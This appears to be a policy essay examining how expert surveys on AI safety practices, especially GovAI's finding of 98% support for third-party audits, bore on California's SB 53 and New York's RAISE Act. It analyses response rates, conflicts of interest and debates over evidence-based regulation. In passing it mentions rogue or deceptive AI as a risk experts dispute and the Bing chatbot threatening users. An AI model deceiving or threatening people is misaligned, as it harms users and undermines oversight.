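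The respondents to GovAI's survey agreed that labs should *commission* audits, which is closer to the contractor model. The panel's argument and the 98% figure therefore support different arrangements, though both are called third-party assessment. Elsewhere, the panel wrote favourably about third-party auditing, and it noted that bills in Illinois and New York would require yearly audits, but it did not ask California to do the same.

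### From the panel into SB 53

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the rewritten bill in *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July 2025. They quoted the California Report at length to explain almost every part of the bill. They also used the international report's three types of risk and cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, but they cited no survey of specialists on the bill or the risks it addressed.

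The bill itself also mentions the working group, but no survey. In the July version, the Legislature "finds and declares" that the group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". The findings give a slightly altered version of the group's assessment of the risks.

| Who wrote it | How they described the evidence on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control |
|---|---|
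| The California working group | "Unclear but growing" |
| The bill's co-sponsors, in their letter of support | "Unclear but growing", quoted from the report |
| Senator Wiener, in his statement to the committee | "Growing" |
| The Legislature, in the bill's findings | "Growing" |

Wiener's statement omitted the word "unclear," which was in the co-sponsors' letter. Wiener could reply that the group itself had described new evidence since its draft. The finding is also cautious, saying only that AI systems "could pose" catastrophic risks unless developers take reasonable precautions. Still, someone who read only the findings would not learn that experts were divided.

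Opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce also quoted the panel, which had warned against deciding who a law covers by the size of the developer, since a small company such as DeepSeek in China could build a powerful model. In July, the committee nonetheless added a minimum annual revenue of $100 million to spare start-ups, and legislators later raised this to $500 million. Staff presented the revenue test as a response to the panel's doubts about relying on computing power alone, which was a fair reading of that passage but ignored the panel's warning about developer size.

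The coalition also asked that the bill follow the panel's idea of marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Staff thought the bill already did this. Both sides accepted the panel's authority, which came from the governor, and argued about what the panel meant. A survey would have been harder to agree on, because opponents could have attacked the choice of respondents.

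### An audit rule that lasted seven weeks

The version of SB 53 that reached the committee in July did not require audits. It would only have required developers to publish information about any outside assessment, including how long assessors had with a model before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could disclose. Wiener then agreed to the committee's proposal for annual audits starting in 2030.

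Under the amendment, a large developer would hire an independent auditor to check whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. The auditor would need experts in both corporate compliance and AI safety, and would send the state attorney general a summary. An auditor who broke the rules could be fined up to $10,000.

The audit in this amendment covered a company's conduct, not its models, so the closest statement in GovAI's survey is the one on auditing governance, which 86.5% of respondents supported. The 98% figure is for a different statement, and citing it in support of this amendment would have been a mistake.

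Staff justified the amendment with four arguments, none of which depended on a count of experts:

1. The working group had argued for independent assessment.
2. Public trust requires it, just as a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams. The Future of Life Institute had used almost the same image in its letter on SB 1047.
3. Energy companies had privately predicted global warming while publicly casting doubt on it, and staff thought that earlier independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis.
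4. Government should help create a market for auditors if business would not do so by itself.

The third argument goes further than the panel did. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that outside assessment could have changed the companies' incentives and given officials better evidence, which is a smaller effect than altering the climate crisis.

The committee had a more immediate reason than a survey to think about audits. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had written two other California bills already in progress that year, AB 1018 and AB 1405, which staff listed among measures to require AI audits or regulate auditors.

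The 2030 date has the clearest origin of any detail in the amendment. In a consultation on the expert working group's draft, commenters complained of few evaluators, no agreed standards and too little access to models. The group reported these complaints, staff quoted its summary, and the committee gave the market four years to grow.

Staff asked in bold type when it was appropriate to require audits. Neither of the specialist surveys could have settled that question, but a survey of auditors, evaluators and AI companies on how soon they could do the work would have been directly useful.

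The audit requirement had been removed by 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal first among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", and staff noted that the requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. They didn't record which opponent had objected or why. The opposition letters they had printed in July were about the earlier text, which had no audit requirement.

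Other changes also weakened outside scrutiny. Developers no longer had to publish how much access assessors had, whether the assessors were independent or what they were forbidden to disclose. Developers only had to report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The bill's whistleblower protection no longer covered contractors, so it would not protect an auditor or outside tester who reported a danger. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

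Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. It sets no standard for those assessments, so a company could probably comply by saying that it uses third parties very little. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to considerably more.

Anthropic supported the September version as an application of "trust but verify". The law provides some verification, because it lets the public compare a company's conduct with its published promises and punishes false statements. But the group had argued that companies can disclose only what they know, and that outsiders should fill the gap. On that point, the Legislature relied more on trust than on verification.

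### "Many experts" appear in September

Staff reused most of the July analysis for the September hearing. In July, they described SB 1047 as an attempt to prevent "catastrophic harms". In September, they changed this phrase to "the potential catastrophic harms that many experts have warned of".

The new wording replaced a more balanced passage. In the July summary, staff had reported the critics' view that the evidence was still too thin to justify regulation, followed by the international panel's account of the dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. By September, staff had removed both from the summary, although the dilemma was still in the body of the document. They may have done so only to save space, because they had to describe many late amendments.

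Later in both versions, they wrote that the danger from rogue or deceptive AI was "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts", partly because the body of evidence was small, though growing. In the next sentence, they cited the several hundred "AI experts" who had signed the extinction statement. The two sentences are compatible, since many people can warn of a danger that others doubt. But a member with five minutes to prepare would probably have read the summary on page 1 without reaching the disagreement on page 14.

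Staff were careful in other places. They wrote that some experts doubted that artificial general intelligence was near or even possible, citing a *New York Times* article. For the opposite view, they cited company chief executives and a forecast by a group of researchers. A researcher survey would have been a better source for both views, because AI Impacts had published the full distribution of respondents' forecasts and the share who expected each outcome.

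### The RAISE Act and its experts

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both houses passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Like SB 53, it requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill's requirements to seat belts and airbags. As evidence of the danger, he cited the International AI Safety Report and companies' own statements, including OpenAI's admission that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The California group used the same admission five days later, and Assembly staff in Sacramento quoted it in July. The admission served as evidence in both states' debates because OpenAI had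 an interest in playing down the danger, or at least in avoiding regulation.

On 31 July the sponsors went further, when Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, claimed a "growing consensus among experts" that the chance to address severe risks through policy might soon pass. He cited "one recent report", linking to the California Report, which warned that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely".

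The sponsors claimed a growing consensus but didn't count how many people agreed, and showing growth requires at least two counts. Their source is the California group, 23 scholars from a few institutions who argued, partly from the history of the internet, that early decisions are hard to reverse. The group also wrote that experts disagree about the probability of the risks. It seems to have believed that experts agree on the need to act soon despite this, but it described its own conclusion and didn't measure anyone else's.

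GovAI's survey and the 2024 survey would not have filled the gap, because neither asked whether governments were running out of time.

The sponsors also quoted the international report's warning about large-scale effects on jobs, hacking, biological attacks and losing control of AI. Bommasani and colleagues had placed the same list under "unclear but growing" evidence and used it to show how far apart experts were. In the New York version, the panel "has warned" that near-future systems may have these results, with no mention of disagreement.

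In December, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) repeated the claim of a growing consensus almost word for word, too late to affect the vote or the governor's decision. The July statement could have influenced Hochul, who had not yet acted. In all of these cases, politicians cited expert panels to argue for their own bill.

Bores made a different argument in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion article for the AI news site Transformer. He described one company that spends six months testing a model and another that spends three and launches first. The slower company loses customers and tests its next model for less time. A legal minimum would remove that pressure. The argument assumes that competition discourages testing, and does not depend on a consensus about catastrophe. Bores wrote that labs were already shortening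 their evaluations.

As evidence of danger, Bores cited research in the journal *Science*, reports on cyberattacks and a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots helped students identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic. The California staff had cited what appears to be the same exercise. The researchers who described it had recommended, as the staff noted in a footnote, that third parties evaluate models before release, which neither state's law requires.

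### How the audit disappeared in New York

An earlier version of the RAISE Act required outside audits. The California group reported that New York was considering annual third-party audits, citing version A of that state's Assembly bill. In July, California Assembly staff called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the two states' bills and treated New York's passage of the RAISE Act as a sign of how important auditing might be.

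The California staff were probably reading the wrong version of the RAISE Act. Their footnote leads to version A, but the New York legislature had passed version B. Neither Gounardes's summary of version B nor Bores's list of the bill's requirements included audits or the whistleblower protections that the California staff attributed to it. Most likely, New York had dropped the audits before the vote, and the California staff then used them as an argument for adding audits to SB 53. By September, the staff had removed that passage from their comparison of the bills.

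The table follows the measure through both states.

| Text | Date | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, version A | Before June 2025 | Annual third-party audits |
| RAISE Act, version B | June 2025 | No audits in the sponsors' summaries |
| SB 53, before the committee hearing | 8 July 2025 | Publish how outsiders assess models, and on what terms |
| SB 53, with committee amendments | 16 July 2025 | Annual audits of compliance from 2030 |
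| SB 53, final amendments | 5 September 2025 | Describe the use of third parties |
| RAISE Act, as the sponsors described the signed law | 19 December 2025 | Describe the use of third parties |

Two legislatures considered mandatory audits within a few months of each other, and both settled for disclosure. Hardly anyone in either debate disputed that independent checks were a good idea in principle. The near-unanimous support for audits in GovAI's survey did not predict whether the measure would survive negotiations over cost, timing and the supply of auditors.

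The signed New York law differs from the June bill in other ways. Bores had said the bill would ban releasing models that a developer's own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous, but the sponsors' account of the signed law does not mention a ban. The Californian staff had reported fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, while the signed law's maximum is $3 million. The sponsors blamed technology lobbyists and investors for spending millions to weaken the bill. They also listed the law's advantages over California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to enforce the law.

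### How state bills borrow from each other

The sponsors' description of the signed New York law closely resembles SB 53. Both laws require developers to explain how they use recognised standards, assess and reduce risks, involve third parties, protect models from theft, respond to incidents and make sure staff follow the plan. Both also require a yearly review and a published justification within 30 days of a change. SB 53 had become law less than three months earlier, and the sponsors compared the two directly. The matching details and close dates are good evidence of borrowing, and no specialist survey matches either law as closely.

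Bommasani and colleagues described Illinois's HB 3506 as sharing New York's aims, with published safety protocols for the most severe risks and annual third-party audits. They encouraged states to align their rules so that developers wouldn't face different ones in each state. Alignment makes sense for companies, but it also lets the first states to legislate make many of the choices for the others. For example, a legislator who starts from California's text has to argue for adding an audit requirement, because that text doesn't include one.

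The newer laws allow for expert opinion after enactment. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to review the evidence every year and recommend whether the Legislature should change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. New York's new office will publish an annual report on AI safety. Officials preparing either document could commission a survey, publish the list of people invited, and ask specialists about specific policy choices, such as whether there are now enough qualified auditors to make audits compulsory.

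## The objection that these surveys manufacture consensus

If officials in California or New York commission a survey of specialists, opponents will probably object, as critics of earlier surveys have, that researchers can manufacture a consensus by choosing whom to ask and what to ask them.

1. The researchers decide who counts as an expert.
2. The statements carry no cost, so respondents never have to give anything up.
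3. Broad wording invites agreement.
4. The researchers or their funders already favour regulation.
5. Summaries turn "our respondents agreed" into "experts agree".

The objection can mean that a survey invited a biased group of experts, asked loaded questions, or was reported under a headline that exaggerates the answers. Each claim needs different evidence, because a survey can have one of these faults without the others.

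### The Unjournal's evaluations of GovAI's survey

The most detailed criticism of GovAI's 2023 survey comes from two anonymous reviewers for the Unjournal. The Unjournal asks experts to evaluate work that is already public, mainly in economics and quantitative social science, and publishes their evaluations without accepting or rejecting the work. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) reported in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both reviewers rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy, and disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second review. The Unjournal obtained that review, *Evaluation 2 of Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2025), through its stream for applied and policy work.

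*Evaluation 1 of Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2025) called the paper "insightful and policy-relevant" and credited it with giving AGI safety measures some empirical grounding. The reviewer worried, however, that safety-minded people were over-represented and that abstract agreement might be a poor guide to what would happen in practice.

The reviewer thought the large share of lab employees made the first problem worse. Lab staff did score the practices higher on average than the other groups, even though they have reasons to resist new obligations on their employers. But their large share raised the overall average only slightly. It was 1.39, and would be about 1.35 if the three groups counted equally. This calculation wouldn't reveal a bias that all three groups share, and the academics and non-profit staff on GovAI's list were also there mostly because they worked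 on AI safety or governance.

GovAI had taken many of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do, and then asked lab staff, among others, whether labs should do them. The second reviewer described the risk as one "where statements selected from labs practices are agreed on by labs themselves", in excerpts published in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025).

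The criticism fits red teaming well, because Schuett and colleagues noted that the practice was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It fits third-party audits less well. OpenAI had announced plans to commission them, but the researchers found no similar statement from the other two companies. Most of the lab employees whom GovAI named worked at Google DeepMind, so they weren't simply approving their employer's public promise, though they may have known about private plans.

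Under the heading "Overstated claims for consensus?", Reinstein and Pacchiardi also quoted a reviewer who objected to the paper's conclusion that AGI labs need to improve their risk management, particularly their risk governance. The reviewer found it "difficult to see how this conclusion can be reached from the paper's results". It's true that the survey answers alone don't support the conclusion, which also depends on Schuett and colleagues' search of public information. They found no sign that the labs had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

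The survey answers were an odd basis for singling out risk governance. The three structures had average scores of 1.3 to 1.4, about the same as the whole list, and enterprise risk management scored only 1.0. The researchers pressed the labs hardest on measures that respondents had not ranked especially high. They may well have been right to do so, since the labs seemed to lack these measures.

Neither the list of contributors to the Unjournal's summary nor the forum post includes a reply from Schuett and colleagues. The only comment under the post is Reinstein's own, from August 2025, which repeats the call for a better follow-up survey. Schuett and colleagues had already conceded much of the criticism in their limitations section. Part of the second reviewer's complaint was that such caveats should have been more prominent in the results, because agreement on a practice "could indicate a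 host of different things".

### The 41 people who did not answer

Non-response is the one part of the objection that simple arithmetic can measure. Of the 92 people GovAI invited, 51 answered, and 50 of those agreed that labs should commission third-party model audits. The views of the other 41 are unknown, so support among everyone invited could have been anywhere from 54% (50 of 92, if none of them agreed) to 99% (91 of 92, if all of them did).

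The same reasoning works for any survey. If *r* is the response rate and *a* is the share of respondents who agreed, agreement among everyone invited must lie between *r* × *a* and *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these bounds is 1 − *r*, the share who didn't answer, regardless of what share of respondents agreed.

| Statement in GovAI's survey | Agreed | Share of those who answered | Lowest possible share of the 92 | Highest possible share of the 92 |
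|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits | 50 of 51 | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| Pause if dangerous capabilities appear | 47 of 51 | 92% | 51% | 96% |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 37 of 51 | 73% | 40% | 85% |
| Commission third-party governance audits | 32 of 37 | 86% | 35% | 95% |

The bounds for governance audits are the widest because that statement was optional, which leaves 55 of the 92 without a recorded view.

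Of the 92 people on GovAI's list, 51 responded to the survey. On the 30 compulsory statements, at least 47 of them had to agree to guarantee a majority of the whole list, even if the other 41 people all disagreed. Support for model audits met that threshold, and support for pausing narrowly did. Majority support across the list isn't certain for notifying a state body or for governance audits, although large majorities of those who answered agreed with both. Legislators therefore have a fairly short list of findings that non-response could not have changed.

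The worst case is unlikely. Support for model audits would fall below 80% only if at least 18 of the 41 experts who did not respond withheld their agreement, and only one of the 51 respondents did. People mostly ignore surveys because they are busy, but some may have ignored this one because they disliked the idea of AGI safety practices. The bounds show how much the result depends on assuming that few did.

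Uuk and colleagues got answers from a quarter of the people they approached for their 2024 survey. For one kind of risk, 87% of respondents thought audits would be effective. If nothing is known about the people who didn't answer, support among everyone approached could be anywhere from 22% to 97%, a gap of 75 percentage points. The gap is 85 points for AI Impacts' survey of conference authors, which had a 15% response rate. That survey's better protection is its organisers' comparison of people who answered with people who didn't, which can reduce the uncertainty about the missing people but not remove it.

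*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, which covers an older and smaller survey, is more open about the problem. The survey put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 answers. The write-up advises caution because people's views might have affected whether they replied, and because the totals leave out many caveats that respondents added.

This arithmetic covers only the experts whom the researchers invited. Suppose that 400 people in the world met GovAI's criteria in 2023. Since 50 agreed on audits, support among the 400 could be anywhere from 12.5% to almost 100%. Answers from all 92 invitees would have given an exact figure for GovAI's list but left the views of the other 308 unknown, so a high response rate is a good sign only if the list was well chosen.

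Readers can't fully judge the invitation list either. Schuett and colleagues named the 33 respondents who gave permission, but the paper doesn't list all 92 invitees. A count of invitees from each sector would help, though a mix of sectors doesn't guarantee a mix of opinions. It would be more informative to know whether the best-known critics of AGI safety work were invited and whether they responded.

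### Agreement that costs nothing

The first Unjournal reviewer asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". GovAI didn't ask respondents this, and the 2024 survey didn't ask about costs either.

GovAI's results contain a rough substitute for the missing question, because some of its statements would have made others more expensive to follow. One was that labs should treat updates to a model much like new models, which would mean repeating their checks, including any audit, far more often. It scored 1.1 on average, compared with 1.8 for the statement on audits, and 13.7% of respondents disagreed with it. The statement that labs should treat models for internal use like models for customers scored 1.0. Respondents weren't thinking only about cost, but their support was weaker for statements that extended the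 same precautions to more models.

Support also fell as statements became more specific. The general idea that labs should put safety restrictions on powerful models scored 1.8, but staged deployment and not releasing unsafe models openly each scored 1.3, and offering access only through an interface scored 1.2. Schuett and colleagues suggested instead that these release statements scored lower because they were still too general, since the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. Both explanations are possible, because a particular method doesn't suit every circumstance the way a principle such as "be careful" does.

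Researchers at Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty when they surveyed their own alignment team on a list of arguments that AGI would end in disaster. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how serious its implications were, and that many of those answers fell in the middle of the scale. The researchers concluded that they should have collected separate scores for the statement and its implications. GovAI's survey also used a single scale, so a respondent who thought audits were a mild improvement and one who thought them essential to human survival could both have ticked "strongly agree".

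Wording creates another problem when specialists use the same words for different things. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen described how people use "red teaming" for different activities, some done by the company itself and some by outsiders. Bogen argued that requirements using the term won't achieve their purpose unless they say what the exercise is for. Red teaming and third-party audits were the two most popular forms of outside scrutiny in GovAI's survey, and respondents had to supply their own definition of each.

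In Verasight's recent poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% of American adults supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. That is only nine points below GovAI's 98%, which partly answers the charge that GovAI's result was a product of its invitation list. But it also makes the 98% weaker as expert evidence, because the specialists' near-unanimous support may reflect the same common-sense liking for second opinions as the public's.

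### Advocacy and conflicts of interest

The charge that researchers favour regulation before they start is harder to test, because it concerns their motives. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a strong version of it against GovAI in a letter to the Attorney General dated 21 November 2024, which is on the committee's website. He wrote that GovAI was a foreign organisation engaged in political activity in the United States and should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who lobby on behalf of foreign interests to disclose it.

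As evidence of political activity, Cruz said that GovAI had sent comments to the administration on AI policy, spoken at the Senate's AI Insight Forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington, and that it was co-hosting a conference with the UK's AI Safety Institute. He also noted that draft federal guidance on the misuse of AI models cited GovAI several times. The law exempts academic work, but Cruz argued that the exemption covers only organisations that do nothing else.

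The rest of the letter is weaker. Cruz cited GovAI's references to unemployment and inequality when he wrote that it "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", and he connected its work to censorship. GovAI's survey, however, was about model audits, security and risk assessment. Cruz showed that GovAI was based in Britain and collaborated with the British institute on research, but he offered no evidence that the British government funded or directed its work.

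Journalists reported the accusation without making it themselves. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* and Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024), a Reuters story, both included GovAI's reply that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The reply didn't address the charge of advocacy, since an organisation can be independent of a government and still have strong views on policy.

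The letter doesn't mention the survey. GovAI researchers had cited the 98% figure in a federal submission in June 2023, which is the kind of activity Cruz was complaining about. But he didn't make that connection or say that GovAI's views had affected the survey's results. The Unjournal's reviewers criticised the survey's methods but made no allegation about funding in their published comments.

People who want strong evidence before strict regulation have also been accused of hiding their interests. A 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, asked for such evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the article's seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. The five included a vice-president of AI research at Meta and founders of companies that regulation might affect.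 The article's publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say which.

Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California Report, Li as one of its three leaders. Bommasani and colleagues listed both only under Stanford, although Li had co-founded the AI company World Labs and Liang had co-founded Together AI. Comparing the report with GovAI's survey by counting listed affiliations would therefore understate the report's commercial ties. GovAI was more open about such ties because it published how many of its respondents worked at AI labs.

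A researcher with an interest in the outcome can count answers correctly and still bias a survey through earlier decisions, such as which practices to list. An advocate of regulation may make those decisions badly without noticing. Schuett and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published their code and most of their data, which limits the bias they could have introduced after seeing the answers, but not while designing the survey.

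### From "respondents" to "experts"

Even careful people with no reason to misdescribe GovAI's sample have done so. The first Unjournal reviewer, who was sympathetic to the survey, wrote that it had found support across "AGI labs, governments, and civil society", but nobody in the sample reported working for a government. GovAI's researchers, who ran the survey, had already made the same mistake in their federal submission, so a legislator's assistant can hardly be expected to avoid it.

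Schuett and colleagues used the phrase "Broad Expert Consensus" in the headline of their own post. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a field that rests on rigorous evidence accumulating over time. By that definition, GovAI measured agreement but not consensus, because respondents did not have to give reasons and their answers could rest on evidence, habit or loyalty to colleagues.

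Bommasani argued that there was no proper mechanism for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy and that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should create one. He rejected several alternatives, including the International AI Safety Report, which he thought should stick to collecting evidence, and the international AI summits, which he thought were too political. Surveys of experts weren't among the alternatives he considered, although he had co-written one the year before.

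His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. IPCC authors reach agreement by discussing the evidence repeatedly, without voting. When they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, and they can set out alternative interpretations and record dissent. A survey is closer to a vote. It can usefully show that people agree before any discussion, but an IPCC-style process is better at testing whether they still agree after debating the evidence.

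### Whether governments should use extinction probabilities

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) that some expert estimates are useless to governments, however carefully they are collected. They start from the idea that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. In their view, a forecaster who gives a probability without explaining it can't provide that justification.

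Narayanan and Kapoor considered three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, but no past cases resemble human extinction caused by AI closely enough. Scientists can sometimes rely on theory, as they do for asteroids, where a well-understood physical relationship lets them infer the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones. No such theory exists for AI, which leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "feelings dressed up as numbers".

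Their main example was a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, a quarter of the estimates were close to zero. The organisers reported that few participants had changed their minds, even though they had paid them to be persuasive.

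Narayanan and Kapoor used mathematics to show why a forecaster's track record doesn't solve the problem. If one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%, the second will badly overestimate rare disasters. Yet if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two will differ on only one event in a hundred, and by a small amount. With a floor of ε, their average scores differ by roughly ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, two standard ways of grading forecasts. The number of forecasts needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so it is about 1/ε⁴ under the first rule and 1/ε⁶ under the second. For ε of 1%, that means around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule or a trillion under the Brier rule.

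They also suspected that the estimates were too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the AI safety community is "a bit insular", they wrote, so its members hear the same warnings repeatedly. The logarithmic rule also encourages uncertain forecasters to lean high, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens. Averaging many people's answers doesn't remove a bias they share. They concluded that "simply surveying a bunch of researchers and presenting aggregate numbers is misinformative", and that policymakers should ignore the result.

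Molly Hickman, who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful, including to policymakers. A reader commenting on the essay argued instead that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set this aside because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Someone who gives more weight to preventing a permanent disaster would put the burden elsewhere, and no survey can settle that disagreement.

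Their argument against extinction percentages is convincing. The AI Impacts medians changed with the wording of the question, as one would expect if they were guesses. The argument is weaker against the specialist surveys, because neither GovAI nor Uuk and colleagues asked for a probability. Another reader of the essay observed that policymakers need to know what a proposed measure would change, and that they can't learn this from an overall probability of doom. Uuk and colleagues did ask what particular measures would change, although the answers were still personal judgements.

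Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risk levels, even if the risk of extinction is negligible. A survey asking specialists which policies do this would be useful to them if respondents also explained their answers. They thought forecasts should be taken seriously only if forecasters explained them, and they praised the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasons at length.

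### The defence of asking specialists

Defenders of the surveys can reasonably reply that the usual alternative, in the cases from Sacramento to Brussels, was an open letter, and that it is much easier to manufacture consensus with a letter than with a survey. A letter's organisers can keep approaching people until they have enough famous names, and nobody has to report who refused.

Unlike an open letter, which records no dissent, GovAI's survey allowed for dissent and published it. Of its 2,285 individual ratings, about a hundred (4.5%) were disagreements. Seven statements had no opponents, but one respondent in six opposed avoiding big jumps in capability.

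Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree with part of this defence. They rejected the content of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, but thought it was "admirably blunt" because the signatories openly expressed concern without attaching a number to it. They had a point about probabilities of doom, where a precise figure suggests a method that doesn't exist. That objection doesn't apply to a count of people who agree with a statement, because those people were actually counted.

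The best evidence against manufactured consensus is that lab staff agreed more than outsiders did. Campaigners trying to build a case against AI companies would be unlikely to choose those companies' employees as half of their sample, and the employees had no obvious reason to tell campaigners what they wanted to hear. The second Unjournal reviewer's criticism weakens this evidence, because labs will approve of practices they already follow. Lab staff's lack of enthusiasm for telling governments before deployment weakens it too. The remaining evidence is that lab staff supported outside audits of models as strongly as everyone else did.

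GovAI's researchers promised not to publish demographic data, because in a group this small an employer might work out who had said what. Without those data, outside researchers can't repeat the comparison between lab staff and others.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Surveys matter most when better evidence doesn't exist yet, so their value depends on how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that many calls for "evidence-based AI policy" set the standard too high, citing examples from politicians, academics and investors. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed SB 1047, saying there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had written that governments should depart from existing regulation only once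 they understood what risks AI added to those of ordinary computer systems.

Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why the available evidence is skewed:

- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023.
- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily test a model for openly offensive statements, but subtle bias and effects on society are harder to study.
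- A disaster may have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without a disaster before it exploded in 1986, and the engineers' good record made the warnings easier to neglect.
- AI researchers aren't representative of humanity, and industry pays many of them. At the 2023 NeurIPS conference, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most accepted papers.

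They then compared the language of the AI debate with that of older campaigns to delay regulation. They asked readers to guess which of three quotations came from a doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, which from a critic of climate action in 1990, and which from the letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress. In all three, the speaker or writer called for more certainty before government acted.

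The tobacco comparison is persuasive, but it fits best with AI harms that researchers have already documented, such as discrimination and scams. By 1965 researchers had studied smokers for years, and the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing data that existed. For an AI-enabled biological attack or a loss of control, the data mostly don't exist, so somebody who asks for more may simply be unconvinced.

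Casper and colleagues' argument helps defenders of expert surveys justify using them before harm is proven. If proof comes only after the harm, a government has to use judgement in the meantime, and a transparent survey is better than an official's impression of what "many experts" think. But the argument doesn't help them defend the choice of experts, because Casper and colleagues' doubts about who does AI research also apply to who answers a survey. A survey of conference authors, such as the one by AI Impacts, would inherit the biases they described, as would a specialist survey in which half of the respondents work at AI labs.

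The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised proposed that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. It also set out four research milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and a plan linking policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues complained that the milestones were "extremely easy to agree with" and too vague for anyone to know when researchers had reached them. The Unjournal's reviewers made a similar complaint about GovAI's statements. People on both sides of the argument about regulation have therefore gathered support with statements too general to test.

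Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 article, argued again for evidence in 2025, first with colleagues in *Science* and then in his paper on NeurIPS. The NeurIPS paper set a demanding standard for rigorous evidence, requiring researchers to produce it by methods that are transparent, replicable and sound. But he also accepted that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly and that governments have made important policy without consulting scientists. He proposed pursuing both evidence and consensus aggressively. He acknowledged that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money and attendance, but thought the conference could manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Casper and colleagues quoted a comparison of the same conference to a health policy meeting paid for by the tobacco industry.

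The two sides agree more about what governments should do now than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues listed 15 objectives for rules that would help governments identify and study risks, and found that six countries and the EU had room for such rules. The California working group, whose report Bommasani helped lead, also favoured rules that would produce evidence. The two sides mainly disagree about restrictions that commit a government to a particular view of the risk, such as bans on releasing certain models.

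Third-party audits come closer to the rules that both sides want, because they produce evidence about a model's risks, and a legislator can want that evidence without believing in catastrophe. Audits become a firmer commitment if a company can't release a model until the model passes, which is the version AI companies feared in Brussels. GovAI's statement on audits could mean either version, so both the cautious and the impatient side could cite the 98% agreement with it.

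### Reporting practices that would answer the critics

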